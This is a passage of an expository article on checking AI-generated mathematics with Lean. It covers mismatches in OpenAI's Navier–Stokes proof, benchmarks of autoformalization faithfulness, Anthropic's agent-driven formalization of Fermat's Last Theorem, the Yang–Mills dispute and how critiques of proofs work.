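The other difference is in inequality (10.19), part of a proof that two solutions of the same fluid problem must be identical. Let $w$ be the difference between their velocities and $\pi$ the difference between their pressures. The function $\chi_R$ equals 1 inside a ball of radius $R$ and fades smoothly to 0 further out. Both versions bound the same integral, $I = \int \pi\, w\cdot\nabla\chi_R$. In the bounds, $B_R$ measures the size of $w$ in this region and $A_R$ measures how sharply $w$ varies there:

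$$\text{Paper:}\quad |I| \leq C\left(\frac{B_R^{3/2}+B_R^{1/2}}{R} + \frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right)$$

$$\text{Lean:}\quad |I| \leq C\left(\frac{(1+B_R^{1/2})(1+R A_R)}{R^2} + \frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right)$$

The paper's bound and the Lean bound have the same final term but differ in their other terms, and $A_R$ appears only in the Lean bound. The paper has an inequality relating $A_R$ and $B_R$, but it goes in the wrong direction to derive the paper's bound from the Lean bound.

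The proofs also differ in how they bound Riesz transforms, which are operations that help express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The paper cites a published theorem about how these transforms act on functions whose absolute value to the power 3/2 has a finite integral. The Lean proof instead uses the case of squares, which follows quickly from Fourier analysis and was probably less work to formalize. It then needs an inequality that introduces a derivative, which is where $A_R$ comes from. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and not just at almost every moment, as in the paper.

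GPT-6 Astra identified each mismatch in about three minutes when asked to compare the paper with the code. The prompts had already named the lemma or inequality and suggested that the translation was unfaithful, so this doesn't show how well the model would have done without those hints. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team found the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking.

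Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's paper is correct, but they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. The Hindustan Times article reports OpenAI's explanation that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

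The formal proof may use a different overall construction from the written proof, but two different estimates don't establish this, because both could belong to the same construction. Settling this would require comparing the whole paper with the whole library. OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate if "results" means the main theorem but not if it includes every numbered estimate.

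It is also unclear how well OpenAI's description of the method fits the paper. OpenAI linked the proof to earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but several groups of experts think it takes a different route, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese report based on Scientific American's coverage. One mathematician, Gonzalo Cao-Labora, thinks the similarities may be mostly superficial. A Lean check can't settle this either, because the kernel doesn't identify which ideas a proof relies on.

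### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system could ever guarantee faithful translation. Their argument uses an imaginary textbook that lists all polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \ldots$ with whole-number coefficients in the variables $n, x_1, \ldots, x_k$. For some particular $e$, the textbook considers the equation

$$p_e(n, x_1, \ldots, x_k) = 0$$

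and defines $n_e$ as the smallest natural number $n$ that makes it unsolvable, meaning that no choice of natural numbers for the other variables satisfies it. The textbook then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and remarks that $(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

The identity holds for every number, but $r_e$ may not exist. If the polynomial is $x_1 + x_2 - n$, then $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ is always a solution, so no $n$ qualifies. A translator can still write a version of the passage that Lean accepts. Mathlib's `sInf` function returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. With `sInf`, $n_e$ is 0, $r_e$ is 1, and the proof compiles.

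The argument then runs as follows:

1. The passage has a faithful translation only if $r_e$ exists. Otherwise, a translator should refuse.
2. A trustworthy translator always answers, with either a faithful translation or a refusal.
3. Such a translator would therefore decide, for every $e$, whether $r_e$ exists.
4. If $k$ is at least 9, no algorithm can decide this, even with the help of a device that solves the halting problem.
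5. More complicated definitions of the same kind lead to harder and harder questions, without limit.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will stop on a given input, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case. Premise 4 uses a later theorem from work on Hilbert's tenth problem. For any program, one can write down a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input $n$. So $n_e$ exists exactly when the program runs forever on *some* input. A device that solves the halting problem could check one input at a time, but if the program stops on every input, the device would never finish checking them all.

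Bastounis and colleagues measure difficulty with the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many successive limits a computation needs. The halting problem has index 1 and the question about $n_e$ has index 2. The harder versions between them cover every higher finite index, so handling all of them in one translator is a problem of infinite index. They therefore call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem with a finite index.

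The mathematics behind premises 4 and 5 rests on standard results, and premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. I am less willing to grant premises 1 and 2.

Premise 1 rests on a confusion between translating a claim and proving it. A false theorem can be translated faithfully even though it has no proof. Similarly, a translator can state the existence of $n_e$ as an explicit hypothesis, or as a separate lemma with a `sorry` for its proof. Either version exposes the textbook's unstated assumption without requiring the translator to know whether it is true. Mathlib even has an alternative to `sInf`, `Nat.find`, that requires a proof that a suitable number exists. Bastounis and colleagues get their result because they require the translation to compile without added assumptions, which makes the translator responsible for the mathematics as well.

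Premise 2 does not allow the translator to abstain. A translator that can answer "I don't know whether this number exists" could be faithful whenever it does translate, though it would leave some inputs untranslated. Lean already works under a similar limit. No algorithm can decide which statements have proofs, but Lean's kernel can still check a proof it is given.

Even if both premises hold, the theorem implies only that any translator that always answers will fail in the worst case, on some $e$. It doesn't imply that the translator will fail often, or on any text a mathematician would write. For any finite collection of papers, a list of correct answers exists, so the theorem can't rule out a translator that handles every paper published so far. The hard cases are polynomials that encode the behaviour of computer programs. An author who defines "the smallest $n$ such that ..." has usually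 proved that such an $n$ exists, and the translator can translate that proof too. Human translators and referees face the same worst case.

The Navier–Stokes mismatches don't illustrate the theorem either. There was nothing ambiguous about the number four in Lemma 8.6.

A project by Meta, which Bastounis and colleagues also discuss, gives a better reason for pessimism about ordinary texts. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Meta's paper, the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, went through that book and concluded that 0% had been formalized accurately. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly by asking other AI systems. This is one reader's judgment of one book, but the failures he describes didn't require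 an undecidable problem.

### What translators do with altered proofs

One can measure how often a translator departs from the written proof by altering a proof on purpose and looking for the alteration in the Lean code. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, did this with competition problems from the test half of miniF2F and with 500 problems from a collection called MATH. They made 2,637 alterations of three kinds:

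- They changed a number. For example, a proof that goes from $2x + 3 = 17$ to $2x = 14$ might now go to $2x = 16$.
- They reversed a symbol, such as $+$ to $-$ or $\leq$ to $\geq$.
- They deleted the justification for a step but kept its conclusion.

Changes to numbers and symbols could be in the theorem or its proof. A translation counts as faithful if it keeps the change or leaves the gap unfilled, and as reverted if it restores the original or fills the gap. The code doesn't have to compile, so a model can get full marks for copying a false step faithfully.

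Two of the seven systems were built to translate proofs. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model on pairs of written and formal proofs, and *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2026) translates a proof step by step. The rest were four models trained to find Lean proofs and one general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the percentage of each system's outputs that were faithful to alterations in the proofs of miniF2F problems, counting only outputs that were clearly either faithful or reverted.

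| System | Changed number | Reversed symbol | Deleted justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover (1.7B) | 7.3% | 3.6% | 42.6% |
| Kimina-Prover (8B) | 5.3% | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 8.3% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 10.1% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

Across both sets of problems, the five systems not built for this task kept a changed number or symbol 6.3% of the time on average. ProofBridge kept 41.8% and ProofFlow 26.1%. In one case, the proof had been altered to rewrite 4 as $5^2$, but ProofBridge wrote $4 = 2^2$. The smaller Kimina model's 42.6% in the last column is misleading because about two thirds of its faithful outputs had an empty proof. Without those, its figure is 12.9%.

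All seven systems preserved changes to the theorem more often than changes to the proof. ProofBridge kept about 80% of the changes to miniF2F theorems. Gemini kept only about 23%, which is also a problem for statement fidelity because Gemini often restored the original theorem instead of translating the one it was given.

We can use these figures to estimate how much a Lean acceptance should raise our confidence in a written proof. Suppose that a theorem is true and its written proof has an 80% chance of being correct. Suppose also that a flawed proof never compiles if the translator preserves the flaw, and compiles as often as a correct proof if the translator repairs it. With a translator that repairs 94% of flaws, the average for the five general systems, an acceptance raises the probability that the written proof is correct from 80% to 81%. With one that repairs 58%, like ProofBridge,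 the probability rises to 87%. It would reach 100% only if the translator repaired no flaws.

The experiment probably makes the systems look somewhat worse than they could. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages repairs, and Gui and colleagues note that explicitly asking the models to preserve errors and gaps might help. The problems are well known, so the models may have remembered the originals. A translation that corrected a number and noted the change in a comment would still count as reverted, although it would be very helpful to a user. Most of the models are also small by 2026 standards. But the cubic example involved GPT-6 Astra, so using a stronger model doesn't automatically fix the problem, and a stronger model may be better at finding repairs.

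Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified which outputs were faithful. Relying on a model for this is less of a worry than usual because, for numbers and symbols, it only had to identify which value the code contained.

Gui and colleagues also paraphrased the original problems and proofs without changing the mathematics. They counted a translation as fully correct if it compiled and a language model judged both the statement and the proof faithful. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's rate of fully correct translations rose from 1.2% on the original miniF2F wording to 12.7% on one of the paraphrases, while ProofBridge's fell from 21.3% to 17.6% on two of them. A translation may therefore fail because of the proof's wording rather than its mathematics.

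Standard evaluations can miss differences between the formal proof and the written one. Jana and colleagues report a measure called semantic correctness, but it compares only the formal theorem with the written theorem, so a system could get a perfect score while ignoring every written proof.

### Keeping track of which step uses which

ProofFlow tries to make the formal proof follow the written one. A language model splits the written proof into steps and records which hypotheses and earlier steps each one relies on. A second model turns each step into a separate Lean lemma whose only hypotheses are those recorded for that step, and a third tries to prove the lemmas.

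Cabral and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem that $x \geq 0$ whenever

$$x^5 + 7x^3 + 5x \geq x^4 + x^2 + 8.$$

The written proof supposes that $x$ is negative. Then the left side is negative because its powers are odd, and the right side is positive because its powers are even, so the inequality fails. ProofFlow produces lemmas for the signs of the individual terms, a lemma for the sign of each side, and a final lemma that may use only the two lemmas about the sides. An ordinary Lean proof passes all the facts about the individual terms to one tactic, `linarith`, which combines three steps of the written proof into one.

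If the prover can use everything established so far, it may bypass steps of the written proof. A proof that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8 starts with $n = 2k + 1$, expands $n^2$ to $4k^2 + 4k + 1$, and rewrites this as $4k(k+1) + 1$. When Cabral and colleagues switched off the restriction on hypotheses, the system proved the expansion but didn't use it, and instead proved the last formula directly from $n = 2k + 1$.

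The restriction helps to test whether a claim follows from the reasons given for it, which is a stricter test than whether the claim is true. But it can't catch every bad reason. Suppose the written proof said that $k(k+1)$ is even *because* $n^2 = 4k^2 + 4k + 1$. That is a non sequitur, but $k(k+1)$ is even for every whole number $k$, so Lean would accept a proof of the lemma that never uses the equation.

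To compare systems, Cabral and colleagues give a proof with $n$ steps the score

$$\text{ProofScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, c_i\, s_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how faithfully the Lean code expresses step $i$. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if the code for the step compiles and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is 1 if the step relies on the right earlier steps and 0 otherwise. They tested four methods on 184 undergraduate theorems, using models that reason at length before answering:

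| Method | Average ProofScore | Proofs that compiled completely |
|---|---|---|
| ProofFlow | 0.545 | 37.5% |
| ProofFlow without the restriction on hypotheses | 0.417 | 35.3% |
| Translating the whole proof at once | 0.279 | 57.1% |
| Translating one step at a time into a single Lean proof | 0.029 | 11.9% |

The last method did slightly better, 0.046, with models that don't reason at length. Translating the whole proof at once produced the most proofs that compiled but scored about half as high as ProofFlow. A developer who chose a system by how often its output compiles would pick whole-proof translation over ProofFlow, which is more faithful.

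ProofFlow's lead over the unrestricted version comes partly from how steps are scored. With the restriction, every step automatically gets $s_i = 1$, whereas a language model assigns the score without it. But the restricted version also proved more of its individual steps, 74% compared with 68%, so scoring doesn't explain the whole lead. The restricted version used about six times as many tokens as translating the whole proof at once.

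Most of ProofFlow's remaining failures are in translating individual steps into Lean. No error was detected in 53% of steps, and 39% failed because the Lean version was faulty, usually in its meaning. This fits ProofFlow's mixed results in Gui and colleagues' experiments. On miniF2F, it left twice as many gaps unfilled as ProofBridge but kept fewer of the changed numbers and symbols. Recording which steps depend on which doesn't stop a model from correcting a number while translating a step.

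### Using a theorem without understanding its proof

The Lean code is most of the evidence mathematicians have for the result in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, says that the community seems to agree the result is correct because the code compiled, and that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, has found it very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof.

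Once Lean has accepted the formal proof, readers can still use the theorem in their own work and stop trying to disprove it. Someone who finds a mistake in the paper will know that a valid proof of the same theorem exists, though repairing the mistake may require a different argument. Readers can also cite any intermediate result in the Lean library, provided they cite the library's version, which for Lemma 8.6 is the bound with five derivatives.

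The paper's own estimates need a separate check before anyone reuses them, and so does its explanation of why the proof works. This matters most to mathematicians who want to adapt the method, for instance to a fluid with no external force, because they need to know which estimates are essential and how far each can be relaxed. At a Royal Society meeting in October, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, complained that AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

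## Which mathematics can be formalized, and at what cost

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper came with a Lean proof that people could compare with the text. Most published proofs have no formal counterpart. In principle, someone with enough patience could write any correct proof from the usual axioms in Lean, but in practice five things get in the way:

- Mathlib may lack a definition. Nobody can state a theorem about Gorenstein rings, for instance, until someone has defined them in Lean.
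- The proof may cite earlier results that nobody has formalized.
- Its steps may be too large. A claim that a paper calls "clear" can take fifty lines of Lean.
- It may rely on a long computation, which the kernel has to repeat or confirm in some other way.
- The claim may have no agreed formal content, or it may be partly about the physical world.

Between late 2025 and late 2026, AI systems greatly reduced the human effort needed to fill gaps in the library, formalize cited results and break large steps into smaller ones, but more labour doesn't help much when people disagree about what a claim means.

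### Algebra problems in 2025

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on algebra at three levels. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems from honours and graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Lean specialists wrote the formal statements, so the models only had to supply proofs. Each model made 64 separate attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if Lean accepted at least one proof.

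The best model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proved 62.7% of the problems in FATE-M and 3% of those in FATE-H. OpenAI's o3 also proved 3% of FATE-H, and no model proved any problem in FATE-X. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, who had two and a half hours for five problems, solved 73% of those from FATE-H and 21% of those from FATE-X in ordinary prose.

The models had more trouble with Lean than with algebra. Nearly all of them worked out a proof in prose first and then translated it into Lean. Mathematicians graded one prose proof per problem from four of the models and found significantly more correct proofs than Lean had accepted in 64 tries. The most common errors in the translations were citing Mathlib theorems that don't exist and misusing Lean's language.

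In FATE-X, 38 problems needed definitions that Mathlib lacked, an average of 2.4 each. Jiang and colleagues wrote these definitions into the problem files, but a definition isn't much use without proved facts about it. Mathlib has many proved facts about prime numbers, whereas a prover given a new definition of a Gorenstein ring must first prove even the simplest facts about it.

### Graduate textbooks in 2026

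In May 2026, Patel and colleagues published results for MathAtlas, their collection of about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. They tested AI models on translating only the statements and definitions into formal code. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and the AI judge CriticLean rated it faithful. The best scores were 9.8% for statements, from a small model trained for translation, and 16.7% for definitions, from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

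Most attempts failed before the judge saw them. Only 28.5% of gpt-oss-120b's definitions compiled, and CriticLean accepted 58.5% of those.

Patel and colleagues also measured how many layers of definitions lie beneath each item. A theorem about Dedekind rings, for example, needs prime ideals, which need ideals, which need rings. The average depth was about 6 in set theory and logic, and about 50 in books on Lie algebras or quantum groups. The best model got 2.6% of the roughly 700 deepest items right.

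These scores underestimate what stronger systems could do in 2026. The models were small or mid-sized, and they answered a prompt without reading Lean's error messages and trying again. Retrying with those messages made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. CriticLean's mistakes also affect the scores.

In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) measure more directly how often gaps in Mathlib are the obstacle to formalization. They collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields and searched Mathlib for what each needed. They wrote Lean statements for 298 and put off the other 23, about 7%, because Mathlib lacked too much of what those problems needed. Some problems in Riemannian geometry, the study of curved spaces, depended on missing definitions and on the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which limits how fast the volume of a ball can grow in such a space.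 Yuan and colleagues chose the problems themselves, so 7% isn't an estimate for mathematics as a whole, and research papers probably need missing material more often.

Proving the 298 statements was harder than writing them. Goedel-Prover-V2 scored highest among the models, at 21.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 10.6% on its own, rather than as part of an agent that runs Lean, reads the errors and tries again. The Fermat project shows how much such agents can add.

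### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In 2026, people and AI systems completed a Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem about the densest packing of balls in eight dimensions, which is related to the Kepler conjecture. Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger target. Buzzard had led a project to formalize it since 2024, with £1 million over five years from a British research council.

The two papers that completed the original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem run to about 150 pages, but they cite a great deal of earlier work. Buzzard planned to follow a more modern proof. In his slides, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he compared this to formalizing the two papers without their references. Even so, he and his collaborators spent most of 2025 on a single theorem, known since the 1960s, that a certain space of functions has finite dimension. The plan allowed him to assume this theorem,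 but he wanted the objects in its proof to be in Mathlib.

Anthropic's agents started formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem on 7 August 2026 and finished on 17 August, references included. They followed a 1995 exposition of the original proof. Buzzard noted in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that the theorem was the last open item on a list of 100 that people had used for 20 years to measure progress in formalization.

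Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. According to Anthropic, the effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements. The work went roughly like this:

1. An agent posts a statement that the proof needs.
2. Other agents usually check whether the statement is true as written.
3. An agent proves it in Lean, and may assume other statements in the graph, including ones that are still open.
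4. A theorem counts as proved when every statement beneath it has a proof.

The second step is natural-language critique, which stops agents from spending days trying to prove false statements, though it isn't needed for soundness. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* quotes an agent that had approved a false lemma on the last day. Before anyone had tried to write a proof, a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

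Progress was faster than the agents expected. On the fifth morning, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. Another step, marked "weeks", took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof contained the difficult part.

People only wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities. But the agents built on Mathlib, and 106 of their files are adapted from Buzzard's project and another Lean library.

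They also saved work by proving only the needed special cases of the deep theorems the argument cites. This is a sensible way to reach one goal, but later users get less than the theorem names suggest. For example, someone whose paper cites the general form of Ribet's level-lowering theorem still has to formalize that form.

### What formalization costs

The run used about six billion output tokens, the units of text a model writes. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates a cost of $300,000, based on a comparable model's price of $50 per million tokens. That is about $10 per theorem, or 2 cents per line of Lean. It isn't what Anthropic paid, because a company can run its own model for less. The estimate also leaves out the earlier failed attempts and the text the agents read, which could add a lot.

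The table compares this run with four other projects.

| Project | Length of formal proof | Time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (finished 2014) | 500,000 lines | About 20 person-years | 5,000 processor hours for one group of inequalities |
| Fermat, Buzzard's project | Unfinished | Five-year grant | £1 million |
| Fermat, Anthropic | 13 million lines | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens |
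| Navier–Stokes with a force, OpenAI | Not reported | 17 hours after the written proof | Not reported |
| Vinogradov's three primes theorem | Not reported | 3 days | Three consumer AI subscriptions |

Vinogradov's theorem is that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. The project matters because people without a laboratory's budget could have done it, though Anthropic researchers ran it.

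The proof is about 150 pages long, but most of the 13 million lines formalize the literature behind it. Buzzard estimates that literature at thousands of pages. If it is 5,000 pages, the agents wrote about 2,600 lines per page. About 2.5 million of the lines are boilerplate that software generated.

Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the original proof was correct, so the formalization barely affected his confidence in the theorem, but it did change his view of what others could formalize. He now expects people to formalize new research as they write it.

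A large formal proof can require more computing time and human work after Lean accepts it. According to The Next Web, Buzzard found that Anthropic's proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on a 96-core computer. It also isn't in a form that Mathlib would accept. Mathlib requires human review and had around 3,000 open proposals at the time, with more than 600 in the active review queue. Other projects can still use Anthropic's code directly, and Buzzard thinks it is robust enough to build on. But if two such projects define the same concept differently, nobody can combine their theorems until someone proves that the definitions agree.

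### Long computations

Cheaper labour doesn't make a long computation shorter. Sometimes a certificate does. In 1903, Frank Cole showed that

$$2^{67} - 1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

Frank Nelson Cole took years to find the factors of $2^{67} - 1$ by hand, but given those factors, a kernel can confirm with one multiplication that the number isn't prime. An AI system or any other program can search for the factors, and nobody has to trust it because the kernel checks the result.

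Many computations have no short certificate. If a proof goes through a million cases, the kernel may have to check all of them, and it runs much more slowly than ordinary compiled code. The Kepler project accepted the slower checking for its inequalities. The alternative is to run compiled code with a shortcut such as `native_decide`, which makes the compiler part of the trusted base.

### Diagrams and word problems

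People can formalize an argument that relies on a diagram, but they first have to state what the diagram shows. A famous false proof that every triangle is isosceles depends on misstating it. In a triangle with corners $A$, $B$ and $C$, let $P$ be the point where the line bisecting the angle at $A$ meets the perpendicular bisector of $BC$. Let $E$ and $F$ be the feet of the perpendiculars from $P$ to the lines $AB$ and $AC$. Congruent triangles give $AE = AF$ and $EB = FC$. Adding these equations seems to give $AB = AC$.

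The addition is valid only if $E$ lies between $A$ and $B$, and $F$ lies between $A$ and $C$. When $AB \neq AC$, one of the points lies beyond the end of its side, so one length is a sum and the other is a difference. A Lean proof would need a lemma for the position of each point, and one of these lemmas would be false. A critic could find the same mistake by asking why $E$ and $F$ lie where the picture shows them.

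Word problems have to be interpreted before they can be formalized. Take the problem "If a bus has 30 seats, how many buses do 100 pupils need?" Lean can prove that 4 is the smallest whole number $n$ with $30n \geq 100$, but it can't determine whether the teachers need seats too. Textbook problems usually have a conventional reading, so formalizing them raises the familiar problem of statement fidelity. Applied problems may have no conventional reading for the formal statement to match.

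### A clinical trial in Lean

Suppose that 20 patients take a new drug and 16 recover. The researchers argue that the drug works, because 16 or more recoveries would be very unlikely if each patient had only a 50% chance. Under that assumption, all $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ patterns of recovery are equally likely. The number of patterns with at least 16 recoveries is given by this theorem, shown without its proof:

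```
theorem at_least_16 :
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 16 20, Nat.choose 20 k = 6196
```

The sum is the number of ways to choose at least 16 of 20 patients. The probability is therefore 6,196/1,048,576, or about 0.6%. Lean can check this arithmetic, and a fuller version could define the probabilities and derive the sum from them.

The argument that the drug works also needs the following claims:

- Without the drug, about half of such patients recover.
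- One patient's recovery doesn't affect another's.
- The doctors recorded the recoveries correctly.
- The researchers didn't test many drugs and report only the best result. With 100 useless drugs, the chance that at least one does this well is about 45%.
- A result this unlikely under the 50% assumption is a good enough reason to believe that the drug caused the recoveries.

A translator could add some of these claims as hypotheses. Lean would then verify that the conclusion follows from them, but someone would still have to check the hypotheses against the hospital's records. A natural-language critic can't see the records either, but it can ask how many drugs the researchers tested, which may matter more than the arithmetic.

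Physical models have the same kind of gap. The Navier–Stokes equations treat water as continuous, although it consists of molecules. No proof about the equations can establish how well they describe water, because that requires experiments.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release is a test of how far formalization had come in new research. OpenAI counts 300 papers with Lean proofs of their main results. A post on Buzzard's blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), says that about 45% of the original 722 papers, or roughly 325, have "some Lean code". Some of the extra 25 or so may have code for only part of the result, or the two counts may follow different rules.

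Neither count shows how many of the other papers are hard to formalize, because OpenAI may have tried to formalize them and failed, or may not have tried.

The three papers that OpenAI withdrew, none of which had Lean code, all failed because of the same sign error. If that error had been equally likely to occur in any of the 722 papers, there would have been about a 58% chance of it occurring in one without a Lean proof. The withdrawals are therefore almost no evidence that the papers with Lean proofs are safer. A much better reason to trust those papers is that Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

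That reason applies only if the Lean code proves the theorem in the paper. The Xena post of 12 November warns that people need to test AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and says that nobody had yet done so systematically for this release. At that date, the release contained several hundred promising candidates for verified theorems, which independent readers still had to confirm.

The release also led AI enthusiasts to call for formalizing all of mathematics now. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but expect a rushed effort to waste resources at best and, more likely, to do lasting damage. Their concern is understandable after the Fermat project, since machines can now produce formal proofs faster than people can agree on the definitions those proofs should share.

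### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have solved the first part of the Clay Institute's prize problem on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. This part is to prove that a quantum version of the theory exists in a mathematically precise sense. The second part is to prove that this quantum version has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

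*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a sharply critical post on a Columbia University blog, quotes OpenAI's timeline: the written proof is dated 9 September, and OpenAI finished formalizing it on 16 October, 37 days later. OpenAI held back the announcement until then because the work was so long and complex.

A committee of five outside physicists received the material but at first published none of it. Some mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in October complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely, according to Hindustan Times. On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that its members had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponds to the problem. They published the code but withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim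 to fully understand".

The committee has since released the manuscript too, after what it called "a good deal of controversy". According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, from the same blog, the manuscript also covers a theory with quarks and a theory based on a larger symmetry called SU(5), and the committee's assessments of both are still highly incomplete.

The main dispute is about what "exists" means. Mathematicians can try to construct Yang–Mills theory in a finite box and then let the box grow without limit. One way to get a limit is a compactness argument. For numbers, compactness guarantees that every bounded sequence has a subsequence with a limit, but different subsequences can have different limits. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has no limit, but taking every second term gives a limit of 0 or 1, depending on the starting term. A similar argument for Yang–Mills would show that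 at least one limiting theory exists, but there could be several.

The official problem statement, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, anticipates this. It doesn't accept a proof of existence by compactness unless other methods establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and a standard list of axioms. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, another post on the Columbia blog, argues that OpenAI proved the kind of existence that the statement rules out, and calls the company's claim extremely misleading.

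The other side also has some support. Jaffe himself is on the committee that declared itself satisfied, and Witten told Mint that the proof is a "very important milestone". Neither fact settles whether OpenAI established enough properties of the limit to meet the exception. Lean can't settle it either, because the disagreement is about how to interpret an English sentence.

The table separates what the Lean proof covers from what it leaves over.

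| Claim | Status after the manuscript's release |
|---|---|
| At least one limiting theory exists, in the sense defined in the Lean code | Lean accepts the proof |
| The Lean code corresponds to the problem | The committee judges that it does |
| The limit in infinite space is unique | Open |
| The theory has a mass gap | Open |
| The result meets the existence part of the prize problem | Disputed |
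| The 1,147-page written proof is correct | The committee doesn't claim to understand it fully |
| Yang–Mills theory describes real particles | Experiments support it with great accuracy |

OpenAI also said its work included "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. According to the Columbia blog, the SU(5) theory can't be a completion of that model because it has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. Even a Lean proof about the SU(5) theory wouldn't resolve this objection, because Lean has no definition of "completion of the Standard Model" to check the theory against.

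Physicists have no agreed statement of what needs to be proved in quantum gravity, as Jonathan Shock, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, points out in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. Until they have one, critics can examine arguments about quantum gravity, but there is no theorem to formalize.

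## How a language model criticizes a proof in natural language

More than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release have no Lean proof, so checking them requires reading them or giving them to a critic. A three-line proof is enough to show what a critic does. The claim is that if $x$ and $y$ are real numbers with $x^2 = xy$, then $x = y$.

1. Suppose that $x^2 = xy$.
2. Divide both sides by $x$.
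3. This gives $x = y$.

The claim is false. If $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, both sides of the equation are 0, but $x$ and $y$ are different. The proof goes wrong in step 2, because nobody can divide by $x$ when $x$ is 0. A useful critique would look like this:

> Step 2 divides by $x$, but $x$ could be $0$. If $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, the equation holds but the conclusion fails. The equation can be written as $x(x - y) = 0$, so it implies only that $x = 0$ or $x = y$.

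A wrong critique can sound just as confident:

> Step 2 ignores negative numbers. For $x = -2$ and $y = 2$, the squares are equal but $x \neq y$, so the claim is false.

Here $x^2 = 4$ and $xy = -4$, so the numbers don't satisfy the proof's starting equation. An author who believed this critique might require both numbers to be nonnegative, but the claim would still be false.

A vague critique gives the author nothing to test:

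> Step 2 lacks rigour. The algebra needs more careful justification.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) avoids this problem by defining a critique as a claim together with a "witness", something a checker can use to evaluate the claim, such as a counterexample. The pair $x = 0$, $y = 1$ is a witness for the first critique. The second critique has a witness that fails, and the third has none.

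### Forms of critique

All three critiques reject the proof and place the error in step 2. If they gave only a verdict or a step number, readers could not tell them apart.

| Form of critique | For the proof above |
|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole proof | Incorrect |
| First wrong step | Step 2 |
| Label for every step | Step 1 correct, steps 2 and 3 incorrect |
| Grade against a rubric | 0 out of 7 |
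| Written objection | Step 2 divides by $x$, which may be 0, as with $x = 0$, $y = 1$ |

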